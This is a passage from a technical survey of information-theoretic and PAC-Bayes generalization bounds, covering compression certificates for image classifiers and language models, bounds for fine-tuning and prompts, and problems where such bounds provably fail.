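The left-hand side is the probability that a random split puts all $b$ errors into the test set. If every test example is wrong, then $b=m$ and the left-hand side becomes $1/\binom{n+m}{m}$, which equals $1/\binom{n+m}{n}$. The right-hand side is that number times $\delta/2$ and a factor that is at most 1 for any non-negative expected regret. The inequality therefore holds, so the theorem never excludes a test error of 100 per cent.

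For example, two training and two test examples have six possible splits. The left-hand side is $1/6$ for two test errors, while the right-hand side is at most $0.025/6$ at $\delta=0.05$, even with zero regret. Intuitively, once Bob knows the split, a very short message can give him a labelling that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The bound still permits every test example to be wrong when there are $a$ training errors, because the left-hand side at $b=m$ is then $\binom{m+a}{a}$ times as large as $1/\binom{n+m}{n}$.

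The theorem for random training has the same defect. It bounds $n$ times the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions whose means are the training error rate and the error rate on all $n+m$ examples. With 15,000 training images all classified correctly and 10,000 test images all misclassified, this quantity is $15{,}000\ln(25{,}000/15{,}000)=7{,}662$ nats. The theorem doesn't rule out this case, because the term for specifying the split alone allows 16,820 nats.

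The theorems also multiply the regret by $2/\delta$, because they use Markov's inequality to turn an average into a high-probability statement. This factor is 40 at $\delta=0.05$. If the split carried no penalty, the 4,100 bits for MNIST, spread over 60,000 examples, would bound the test error at about 7 per cent without this factor and 273 per cent with it.

A better code would not by itself remove the drawback of the split, because the description length omits an essential part of what the weights contain, their information about the inputs. By the chain rule, the weights' total information about the training set is this omitted part plus their information about the labels given the inputs. If the inputs determine the labels, the second part is zero for every deterministic procedure, including one that stores its training set in a table and gets half of all new examples wrong.

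Such a procedure would still have large regret, because it would keep predicting new labels badly. This suggests a more direct guarantee. Each example is new to the network that predicts it, so the error rate during the sequential run is a fair estimate of the average population error of the networks along the way. With 15,000 examples, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences shows that the estimate is at most 1.0 percentage point too low with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This guarantee needs no information term, but it covers the average error of the intermediate networks, not the error of the final one.

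### How well regret follows the gap

Yang and colleagues used the 540 CIFAR-10 configurations of Kawaguchi and colleagues, including the same random subsets of 15,000 images. They divided each subset into up to 40 blocks of growing size, and trained on all earlier blocks before encoding the next. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with both the loss gap and the error gap.

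These numbers are higher than those in the earlier study, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues copied the older results from the publication instead of computing the information estimates on their own networks. They trained with an initial learning rate of 0.1, whereas Kawaguchi and colleagues report 0.01. They also calculated correlations only for networks with a training accuracy above 85 per cent. They say the earlier study used the same filter, but Kawaguchi and colleagues mention it only for the toy task, and their summary of the 540 networks includes accuracies down to 54 per cent. The comparison also omits the best combined measure, at 0.851, and lists the next best, at 0.844.

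More fundamentally, the regret already contains losses on examples the network has not yet trained on. Divided by the number of training examples, it is

$$\frac Rn=(\text{average loss on new examples during the run})-(\text{final training loss}),$$

while the gap is the loss on new examples at the end minus the same final training loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the last block has about 1,800 images, and the network that encodes them has trained on the other 13,200. Its loss on this block is an ordinary validation loss for a network trained on 88 per cent of the data. A strong correlation is therefore unsurprising and says little about whether short descriptions explain generalization. A useful baseline would be the loss on the last block minus the final training loss, which takes no more computation than the regret, but Yang and colleagues do not report it.

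The mutual information estimates do not have this advantage in the same form, so the comparison with the whole-network weight information, 0.92 against 0.25, is uneven. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of fitting a Gaussian to millions of weights. That difficulty probably matters, but so does access to new examples.

For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training images and report Pearson correlations above 0.9. They excluded three networks with negative regret and training accuracy below 25 per cent, because small networks with very strong weight decay had failed to fit the data. A negative regret cannot limit a description length, so excluding them is consistent with the theory, but it means the result applies only to networks that fit reasonably well. The set is also narrow, since 57 of the 99 networks are copies of ResNet-34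 that differ only in the dropout rate and the random repeat. Dropout affects both the training loss and the gap, so it could be a common cause of the kind Jiang and colleagues describe. They do not compare these results with mutual information, because the estimates of Kawaguchi and colleagues did not finish within 48 hours.

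## Computing a numerical bound for a trained network

Mutual information is the average KL divergence under the best possible prior, which nobody knows. To get a number for one trained network, researchers instead fix a prior or a code before seeing the data and measure the network against it. They often call the resulting bound on the error rate a certificate.

### Counting the bits of a compressed network

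Suppose a code describes the trained network $h$ in $C$ bits. A decoder also has to know where the description ends, which takes up to about $2\log_2 C$ further bits. The union bound with unequal shares then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(h)\;\le\;L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a network compressed to 8,000 bits, with 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$, the three terms in the numerator are 5,545, 18 and 3 nats, so the bound on the gap is 23.6 percentage points. If the compressed network mislabels 5 per cent of the training examples, its error rate on new ones is at most 29 per cent.

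A sharper formula gives a tighter bound when the training error is small. A network with population error $q$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability $(1-q)^n$, which is tiny unless $q$ is small. With zero training error, the same 8,000 bits limit the population error to 10.5 per cent. With a training error of 5 per cent, the version of the bound based on the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions gives 22 per cent.

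It takes a special training method to get down to 8,000 bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, write the weights as $\theta=\theta_0+Pv$. The starting weights $\theta_0$ and the matrix $P$ are random but fixed in advance, so they add nothing to the description. Training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $v$. It rounds each of them to one of $\ell$ levels, which it also learns, and arithmetic coding gives the common levels shorter codes. If $H$ is the entropy of the levels in bits, the total is at most

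$$\lceil dH\rceil+\ell\,(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil)+2.$$

Encoding 3,500 numbers with seven levels and an entropy of 2.2 bits takes 7,898 bits. Tuning $d$, $\ell$ or the learning rate on the training data adds a few more bits.

The bound covers only the network that the code describes, which here is a rounded network restricted to a random subspace.

### The first certificates for image classifiers

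In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed a bound by randomizing a network's weights instead of compressing the network. Langford and Caruana had earlier done this for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy trained ordinary networks on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced the trained weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on them, and adjusted its mean and each weight's variance to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights instead of zero, so the KL divergence reflects only how far training moved the weights.

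For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats. The randomized network had a training error of 2.8 per cent, and the bound on its population error was 16.1 per cent. The square-root formula would have given a bound of about 24.5 per cent. For a network with five times as many weights, the bound was 22.3 per cent. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

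This certificate covers a network that draws new weights for every prediction, which had a test error of 3.4 per cent. The original network, which has no certificate, had a test error of 1.8 per cent.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) then applied compression to standard networks. It reached an error bound of 96.5 per cent on ImageNet, where random guessing has an error of 99.9 per cent, and describes its bounds as far from tight. The table compares the error bounds that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 with the best earlier ones, in per cent and at 95 per cent confidence. The results in the last two columns start from weights trained on a different data set or on part of the same one.

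| Data set | Best earlier bound | Random starting weights | Weights from other data | Weights from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 46.5 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

The MNIST network takes up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. The ImageNet network takes up 46.3 kilobytes, for which the square-root formula allows a generalization gap of about 32 points. Most of its 93.5 per cent error bound must therefore come from training error, which is high because a network compressed this heavily no longer fits the data well.

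### Priors that have already learned the task

The lowest numbers in the table come from a method that Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) had used in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. They trained a network on part of the training set and centred the prior on its weights. Starting from those weights, they trained a randomized network and computed its certificate on the examples that had not been used to train the first network. The certificate is valid because the prior is independent of those examples.

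On MNIST, the certificate was 1.55 per cent for a randomized network with a test error of 1.04 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the prior was trained on 35,000 images, and the other 15,000 were used to certify a 15-layer network. The certificate was 16.7 per cent and the test error 14.75 per cent.

However, the CIFAR-10 prior already had a test error of 14.9 per cent, and the KL divergence between prior and posterior was only about 5 nats. Nearly all the learning had taken place before the part of training that the bound covers. Testing the prior directly on the 15,000 images would have given a bound 1.0 percentage point above the measured error, by Hoeffding's inequality.

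Lotfi and colleagues (2022) made this comparison and found that the simple test matched or beat earlier certificates with learned priors. Their own compressed networks behaved the same way, often hardly moving from the prior. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) likewise concludes that on CIFAR-10 this approach amounts to a train–test split with added complexity. I would therefore count only the bounds with random starting weights as guarantees about all of training. Bounds that start from weights trained on other data are in between, since they cover the fine-tuning but not the earlier training.

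Other recent work tries to certify the deployed network itself. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that many earlier bounds hold only for randomized or compressed networks, and it develops bounds for the trained network as it is. A certificate can also be transferred from a substitute network to the deployed one. If the two disagree on at most 3 per cent of new inputs, their error rates differ by at most 3 percentage points, and measuring the disagreement takes new inputs but no labels. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) studies bounds from certifiable substitutes.

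### Language models and whole documents

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, and the tokens in a text are not independent, so the formula for compressed networks does not apply directly.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve the first problem by smoothing the predictions. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they use

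$$p_h(x_i|x_{<i})=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i|x_{<i})+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

After smoothing, every token has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss lies in an interval of length $\Delta=\log_2(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $\Delta$ is 18.8 bits, and smoothing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token. The bound for compressed networks then applies, with $\Delta$ multiplying the square root.

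For the second problem, they treat whole documents as the independent examples. A corpus of 9 billion tokens has only millions of documents, so with far fewer examples the compression has to be extreme. They train GPT-2 models from scratch in a random subspace of low-rank weight changes, where each change to a weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices.

For the model with 124 million weights, the bound is 12.12 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15.62 bits for a uniform guess. The compressed model's validation loss was 10.53 bits, so its bound is fairly close, but the model often writes ungrammatical text. A normally trained GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits and a bound of 70.76 bits.

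The same work reports that larger models have better bounds, but the improvement is small (12.01 bits for 849 million weights). The bound on the share of wrongly predicted tokens did not improve (96.51 per cent, against 96.41 for the smallest model).

### Counting tokens instead of documents

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to use every token. Imagine reading the corpus from left to right with a fixed model. Before each token, the model has an expected loss given the text so far, and after it an actual loss. The difference between the two averages zero given everything that came before, even though the tokens depend on each other. A running sum of such differences is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits it just as Hoeffding's limits a sum of independent terms.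 For $m$ tokens, this gives

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^mE\big[-\log_2p_h(X_i|x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]\;\le\;-\frac1m\log_2p_h(x_{\le m})+\hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of the interval lengths, which can now differ from token to token.

With billions of tokens, compression can be much milder. Rounding the weights of a published model after training is enough. The table gives bounds in bits per token.

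| Model | Examples | Bound | Uniform guess | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 | smoothed model trained in a subspace |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 | published model, rounded and smoothed |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 | published model at 2 bits per weight, smoothed |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 | published model at 2 bits per weight, smoothed |

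The LLaMA2 bounds use a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong is 47.5 per cent with 7 billion weights and 58.3 per cent with 70 billion. The larger model predicts the corpus better but takes more bits to describe. At 2 bits per weight, the complexity term is about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

These rounded models write good text, so the certified model is now close to one that people would use. But the left-hand side of the bound is now the average loss when the contexts in the corpus stay fixed and only the next tokens are redrawn, rather than the loss on new documents. If each context determined its next token, redrawing would change nothing, so a lookup table of the corpus would have no gap between this loss and its training loss, however badly it did on new text.

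Lotfi and colleagues reply that many tokens can follow most contexts in real text, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model must generalize to score well on redrawn tokens. They also estimated the loss on redrawn tokens for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using a LLaMA2 model to supply the new tokens. This loss had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though GPT-2 comes in only four sizes. The limitation matters less for their antibody models, because biologists often start from a known sequence and ask for mutations.

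*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of active features in a dictionary of sparse features, instead of on the model's weights. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, while uniform guessing gives 15.62 and 17.97. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 and is vacuous. So far, this approach gives much weaker bounds than rounding the weights.

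### What scale changes in the bound

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) ask why larger language models should generalize better. They consider compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed computing budget between model size and data to minimize the loss. The best ratio is roughly 20 training tokens per weight at every scale.

They replace Azuma's inequality with one that takes the variation of the loss into account. Let $N$ be the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $b$ the bits per weight after rounding. The complexity per token, in nats, is essentially $\mathcal C=(N/D)\,b\ln2$. With high probability, the loss of the rounded and smoothed model, again on redrawn tokens, is at most the original model's training loss plus

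$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+(\text{rise in training loss from rounding}).$$

$\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around what the model itself expects, and $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ is the cost of smoothing.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public corpus, at 4 bits per weight. In this setting $\mathcal C=0.139$, and the terms $\mathcal C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ add up to 2.0 nats. These two terms are the same for every model size because $N/D$ is constant. According to the curve they fitted to $\Sigma$, the variation term falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to 0.12 at 7 billion. The rounding term also shrinks as models grow, but they left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not round properly.

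The "provably" in the title therefore covers the inequality, which is a theorem, but not the decline of $\Sigma$ and of the rounding error, which was measured on one family of models. This decline affects only a small part of the bound. Training on more tokens per weight would make a larger difference. At 200 tokens per weight, the two constant terms would drop from 2.0 to about 0.3 nats.

Finzi and colleagues also try prequential regret in place of the stored bits. The regret grows more slowly than the data, so the complexity per token would fall with scale. For the Pythia models, the resulting bound is looser. It is also not a strict guarantee, because the calculation subtracts the length of one particular encoding of the data given the final model, which may be longer than the shortest possible description used in the argument.

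### Certificates for fine-tuning and prompts

When training makes only a small change to an existing model, the code has to describe only that change. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward depends on an answer that the model samples at random, so it can vary even for the same problem.

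They separate the sampling noise from the model. Adding independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to the (temperature-scaled) score of each token and taking the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, $m$ training problems and $k$ sampled answers to each, the expected reward falls short of the measured one by at most

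$$\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a change of 100 bits, 10,000 problems and 16 answers each, this is 8 percentage points at $\delta=0.05$.

To get such short descriptions, Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher model in the usual way. They then train a student to imitate the teacher on answers the student generates. The student's weight changes can depend on just one trainable number. Finally, they round the student's trainable numbers. The teacher adds nothing to the bound, because the bound holds for every possible student, regardless of how it was found.

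On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' performance. Their guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of their measured accuracy and higher than the base model's accuracy. These are strong results for models with billions of weights, but the guarantee applies only to the students, not the teachers. It also requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. If the base model's original training data included those problems, the prior depends on them and the guarantee does not hold.

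The learned part can also be text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives non-vacuous bounds for optimized prompts by using more informative priors. For example, suppose a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 is chosen using 1,000 examples. If the prior treats all prompts as equally likely, the union bound allows a generalization gap of 33 points. If the prior favours natural text and gives each token a probability of $e^{-3}$ on average, the bound falls to 18 points. It applies to the prompt and model exactly as one would deploy them.

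### An ideal learner and data from a random network

Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning*, instead use information to study how many examples it takes to learn the network that generates the labels. They assume that this is a random deep network and that the learner is an ideal Bayesian whose prior is the distribution the network was drawn from.

The worked case of 8,000 bits shows how such an analysis differs from a certificate. Suppose the labels come from one of $2^{8{,}000}$ equally likely networks. The ideal learner predicts each label by averaging over all of them, weighted by how well they fit the earlier examples. By the chain rule, its expected total excess log loss, compared with a predictor that uses the true network, equals the information that the labels reveal about the network. This is at most 8,000 bits, or 5,545 nats, however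 many examples there are. Over 50,000 examples, the average is at most about 0.11 nats per example.

Jeon and Van Roy prove that the number of examples needed grows at most linearly with depth if the data come from deep ReLU networks, and at most quadratically if they come from infinitely wide networks with a bounded sum of weights. Some earlier bounds grew exponentially with depth. The result shows that depth alone need not make learning hard, but it does not provide a numerical bound for a network trained with SGD on photographs. Real data may not come from either kind of network, and SGD does not average over all possible networks.

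### What a certificate adds to a test set

Anyone with 10,000 fresh labelled examples can test the finished network directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true error rate is then at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of its size or training. At the low error rates reported by Dziugaite and Roy, the margin is 0.5 points. To match the 1.2-point margin with 50,000 training examples and the square-root formula, a code would have to describe the network in about 10 bits.

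The test also applies to the deployed network itself, without rounding or added noise. Using the same test set to choose the best of 1,000 networks raises the margin only to 2.2 points, if the networks were fixed before anyone saw the test results. CMI bounds have no advantage here, because estimating them also requires unused labelled examples. In the ResNet-50 experiment of Harutyunyan and co-workers, the bound on the gap was 16 points, while a test on the 20,000 unused images would have had a margin of 0.9 points.

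A common argument for certificates is that they let one use all the data for training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this self-certified learning and also use the certificate to choose hyperparameters, which would otherwise require a validation set. In over 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors.

The value of this depends on how much the extra training data help. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 15 layers, ordinary training on 47,500 images gave a test error of 14.1 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for the network trained on 35,000. Holding out another 12,500 images therefore raised the test error by about 0.8 points, less than the 1.9-point gap between the certificate and the test error of the randomized network.

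With very little data, every example matters more, but certificates are harder to get. Holding out 100 of 200 examples for testing gives a margin of 12 percentage points. A certificate computed from all 200 can match that margin only if the prior gives the chosen model a probability of at least 1 in 20. Such a probability is realistic for a choice among a few prompts, but not for the weights of a network trained from scratch.

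A numerical bound might explain why a network generalizes, and experiments by Lotfi and colleagues (2022) give this some support. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one of the same size and had a smaller error bound. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local structure that convolutions use. When they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100 per cent. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound was 74.7 per cent with SGD and 75.3 per cent with training on all examples at once, so the noise of SGD does not seem necessary for a compressible solution.

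Even a valid bound explains only part of why a network generalizes. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 58.2 per cent on the error rate is better than the 90 per cent expected from guessing, but still well above the error of a good network. These bounds are also lower for smaller networks, although larger ones usually generalize better. A network that nobody has managed to compress may still generalize well, because the theorem shows only that compressible networks generalize, not that other networks don't.

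## Recognizing problems where information bounds must fail

A vacuous bound may only mean that nobody has found a good enough prior, code or estimator. But for some learning problems, every accurate learner reveals so much about its training data that certain bounds must be large, even though the learner generalizes well.

### Thresholds on a fine grid

On a line of points numbered from 1 to $N$, a threshold $k$ gives label 1 to every point from $k$ upwards and label 0 to the rest. Thresholds are easy to learn because, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, any threshold that fits 72 training examples has an error rate of at most 5 per cent, whatever $N$ is.

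*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) showed that $I(S;W)$ can still grow without limit as the grid gets finer, for learners that always return a threshold and make no training errors. If the training data has label 0 at point $i$ and label 1 at a later point $j$, such a learner must return a threshold between $i+1$ and $j$.

On a grid of four points, the learner must answer 2 for the pair (1, 2) and 4 for the pair (3, 4). For (1, 3) it can answer 2 or 3. If it answers 3, the pairs that contain point 1 get at least two different answers, 2 and 3. If it answers 2, the pairs that contain point 3 get at least two different answers, 2 and 4.

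The argument repeats each time the grid doubles. Each half contains a point whose pairs get several different answers, all within that half. When these two points are paired, the answer falls in one half, so it differs from every answer that the other half's point already had. On a grid of $2^k$ points, some point therefore has $k$ partners that all lead to different answers. At least half of these partners lie on the same side of it, so a single true threshold can label them all. If the data distribution picks one of these same-side partners at random, the learner's answer reveals which one, which is $\log_2(k/2)$ bits of information.

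This grows very slowly, like $\log\log N$. Bassily and colleagues also lose a factor of about $n^2$ because a training set rarely has exactly this form, but *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removes that factor. Even without that loss, the argument yields only 5 bits for 64-bit numbers. A threshold on such a grid contains at most 64 bits, or 44 nats, which limits the gap to 2.1 percentage points with 50,000 examples. The finite-input assumption therefore solves this problem, and the impossibility applies to ideal real numbers.

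Livni and Moran extended the result in 2020 to learners that make training errors or return something other than a threshold. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) states that every learner has some noise-free distribution on which either its KL divergence from the prior is arbitrarily large or its loss exceeds 1/4. This holds even if the prior is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) derives the same kind of failure for every class with infinite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time.

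In these theorems, the learner is fixed first and the distribution is then chosen to make it fail. Bassily and colleagues show that if the input distribution is known in advance, a learner can be designed that needs only a number of bits proportional to $d\log n$, for any class of VC dimension $d$ and however fine the grid. Rounding a threshold to one of 1,000 evenly spaced values worked in the earlier example because the inputs were known to be uniform. If all inputs lay within one rounding interval, the same rounding would make the classifier inaccurate. CMI avoids this problem for every distribution because it conditions on the supersample, which already contains the digits of each candidate threshold.

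### A convex problem that defeats gradient descent bounds

In stochastic convex optimization, each example $z$ defines a loss $f(w,z)$ that is convex in the weights $w$, so between any two weight settings, the loss never rises above the straight line joining their losses. The weights lie in a ball of radius $R$, and moving them a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$. The aim is a small excess loss, which is the population loss minus the lowest possible population loss. With suitable steps, gradient descent reaches an excess loss and a gap of order $LR/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions.

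Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, asked whether information bounds can reproduce this rate. They adapted the standard bounds to this setting,

$$\text{gap}\le LR\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{n}},\qquad \text{gap}\le LR\sqrt{\frac{8\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}},$$

and then constructed a problem on which both fail. Each example consists of $d=\tfrac32n^2 2^n$ fair random bits, and the loss is

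$$f(w,z)=\sum_i z_iw_i^2+\lambda\langle w,z\rangle+\max\{0,\max_i w_i\}$$

with a tiny $\lambda$.

With so many coordinates, about $1.5n^2$ of them are zero in every training example by chance. For these coordinates, the first two terms vanish from the training loss, and the third moves each corresponding weight one step away from zero. All other weights stay much closer to zero. The trained weights therefore encode which coordinates are zero in every training example.

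An observer with the supersample can use this list to identify the training examples. With $n=10$ there are 153,600 coordinates, about 150 of them on the list. Every training example is zero on all 150, while an unused example has a $2^{-150}$ chance of being zero on all of them. CMI therefore grows in proportion to $n$. If the observer learns nearly every coin flip, the CMI bound is about 9.4 for every $n$, although the losses only range from about 0 to 2 and the true gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The weight information is larger still, growing like $n^3$, since it takes about $n$ bits to name each coordinate on the list.

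Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help. At $n=10$, the weights on the list have size 0.014. Noise with a total length of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.00026 per weight, so the list can still be read from the noisy weights. Noise strong enough to hide the list would move the weights so far that the loss changes by a constant amount. Haghifam and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, the information term and the noise penalty together stay above a positive constant at every noise level, even one chosen with knowledge of the data distribution. The classical and conditional PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problem.

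The penalty uses absolute values, which rules out the kind of circularity that affects the tightest version of Peng and colleagues' SGD bound.

### Every accurate learner needs more information in higher dimensions

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) rules out solving such problems with less mutual information by switching to another algorithm. Each example $z$ is a vector of $d$ independent coordinates, each equal to $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with its own unknown bias. The loss is the simple convex function $\|w-z\|^2$, so the best weights $w$ are the mean of the distribution. A learner that returns the average of its $n$ training examples has an excess loss of at most $1/n$ and a generalization gap of at most $2/n$, regardless of $d$.

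The proof looks at one coordinate at a time. An estimate that is accurate for every possible bias has to follow the data, so it must correlate with the training examples. Livni shows that a correlation of $\beta$ between two suitably scaled variables requires at least $\beta^4/8$ nats of mutual information. Because the coordinates are independent, these contributions add up. For every learner with excess loss at most $\varepsilon$, there are biases for which

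$$I(S;W)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;S_i)\;\ge\; c\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5n^6}$$

for some constant $c>0$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed does not depend on $d$, but the information does. The single-example bound of Bu and colleagues therefore fails along with the original one.

The constant in the proof is very small, so with 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem guarantees one nat of information only if $d$ exceeds about $3\times10^{36}$. Natural learners reveal far more than this minimum. With a million unbiased coordinates, the average of 1,000 examples contains about 500 nats of information about each example. Since the losses range from 0 to 4, we can take $\sigma=2$, which gives a single-example bound of about 63, while the true generalization gap is 0.002.

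That number depends heavily on the choice of $\sigma$. For fixed weights, the loss varies only through $\langle w,z\rangle$, a sum of a million small independent terms that mostly cancel. The loss is therefore sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=0.002$, and with this value the same 500 nats give a bound of 0.063, which no longer grows with $d$. Using this value requires knowing that the coordinates are independent. Still, the learner's information makes the bound loose on this problem mainly because the bound multiplies it by the full range of the loss.

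### Accuracy and memorization

Livni left open whether CMI does better. A learner can keep its CMI low by training on only $\sqrt n$ of its $n$ examples, but then the bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Attias and co-workers showed in 2024 that an optimal learner cannot have low CMI on every distribution. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) restates their theorems. The examples are again vectors with coordinates $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and the loss is $-L\langle w,z\rangle$. For every learner with excess loss at most $\varepsilon$, some distribution makes CMI at least proportional to $(LR/\varepsilon)^2$. The best learners need only about $(LR/\varepsilon)^2$ examples to reach excess loss $\varepsilon$, so their CMI is proportional to $n$ and the bound stays at a fixed multiple of $LR$.

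The true gap is $L$ times the average of $\langle W,\bar z-\mu\rangle$, where $\bar z$ is the training average and $\mu$ is the true mean. The gap is therefore at most $LR/\sqrt n$ for any learner.

Attias and co-workers also proved that such learners memorize, meaning that an adversary can recognize their training data. The adversary knows the data distribution and the trained weights, and judges one example at a time whether it was used in training. With probability at least one third, it recognizes a number of training examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The probability that it mistakes any of $n$ fresh examples for training data can be made arbitrarily small if the dimension is high enough.

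When a learner outputs the average of its training examples, an adversary can recognize those examples almost perfectly even though the generalization gap is tiny. With 1,000 examples, a million unbiased coordinates and $L=1$, the inner product of the average with a training example is about 0.001. With a fresh example, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.00003. The two kinds of example are therefore easy to tell apart, but the gap is only 0.001. CMI measures how easily the adversary can distinguish them, not how much their losses differ.

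### Replacing the range of the loss by stability

Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, keep the information term but multiply it by a smaller number. Let $\beta$ be the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any example. For deterministic training they prove

$$|\text{gap}|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{I(W;S_i)}.$$

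A new conditional information measures how much an observer can learn about which of two networks trained on a given example. The observer sees the example and both networks, whose training sets are identical except that one contains a different example in its place. This information is at most $\ln2$ nats, so the resulting bound is at most $1.18\beta$.

In a test case from Haghifam and colleagues, each of the $n$ training examples is one of $2n^2$ directions, chosen at random, and the loss on an example is minus the weight in its direction. Gradient descent ends with a weight of about $1/\sqrt n$ in each direction in the training data and zero elsewhere. With 10,000 examples, the generalization gap is about 0.01, but the older information bounds never fall below a positive constant, however large $n$ is. Replacing one training example changes the loss on any example by about 0.01, and a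 newer bound that uses this fact is about 0.012.

But stability alone gives a slightly better bound here, because the expected gap never exceeds $\beta$. The combination is more useful when $\beta$ is large and the information is small. Suppose the examples are $z_0$ and $-z_0$, equally likely, and the learner moves as far as it can towards whichever it saw more often. One example can then reverse its choice, so $\beta$ is as large as the range of the loss. Yet the weights contain at most one bit, so the combined bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as the true gap does.

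Wang and Mao acknowledge that networks with zero training error tend to be unstable. If a network fits a mislabelled image that it would otherwise classify differently, removing that image from the training set changes the network's error on it from 0 to 1, so $\beta=1$ and the improvement disappears.

### Measuring the information after a random projection

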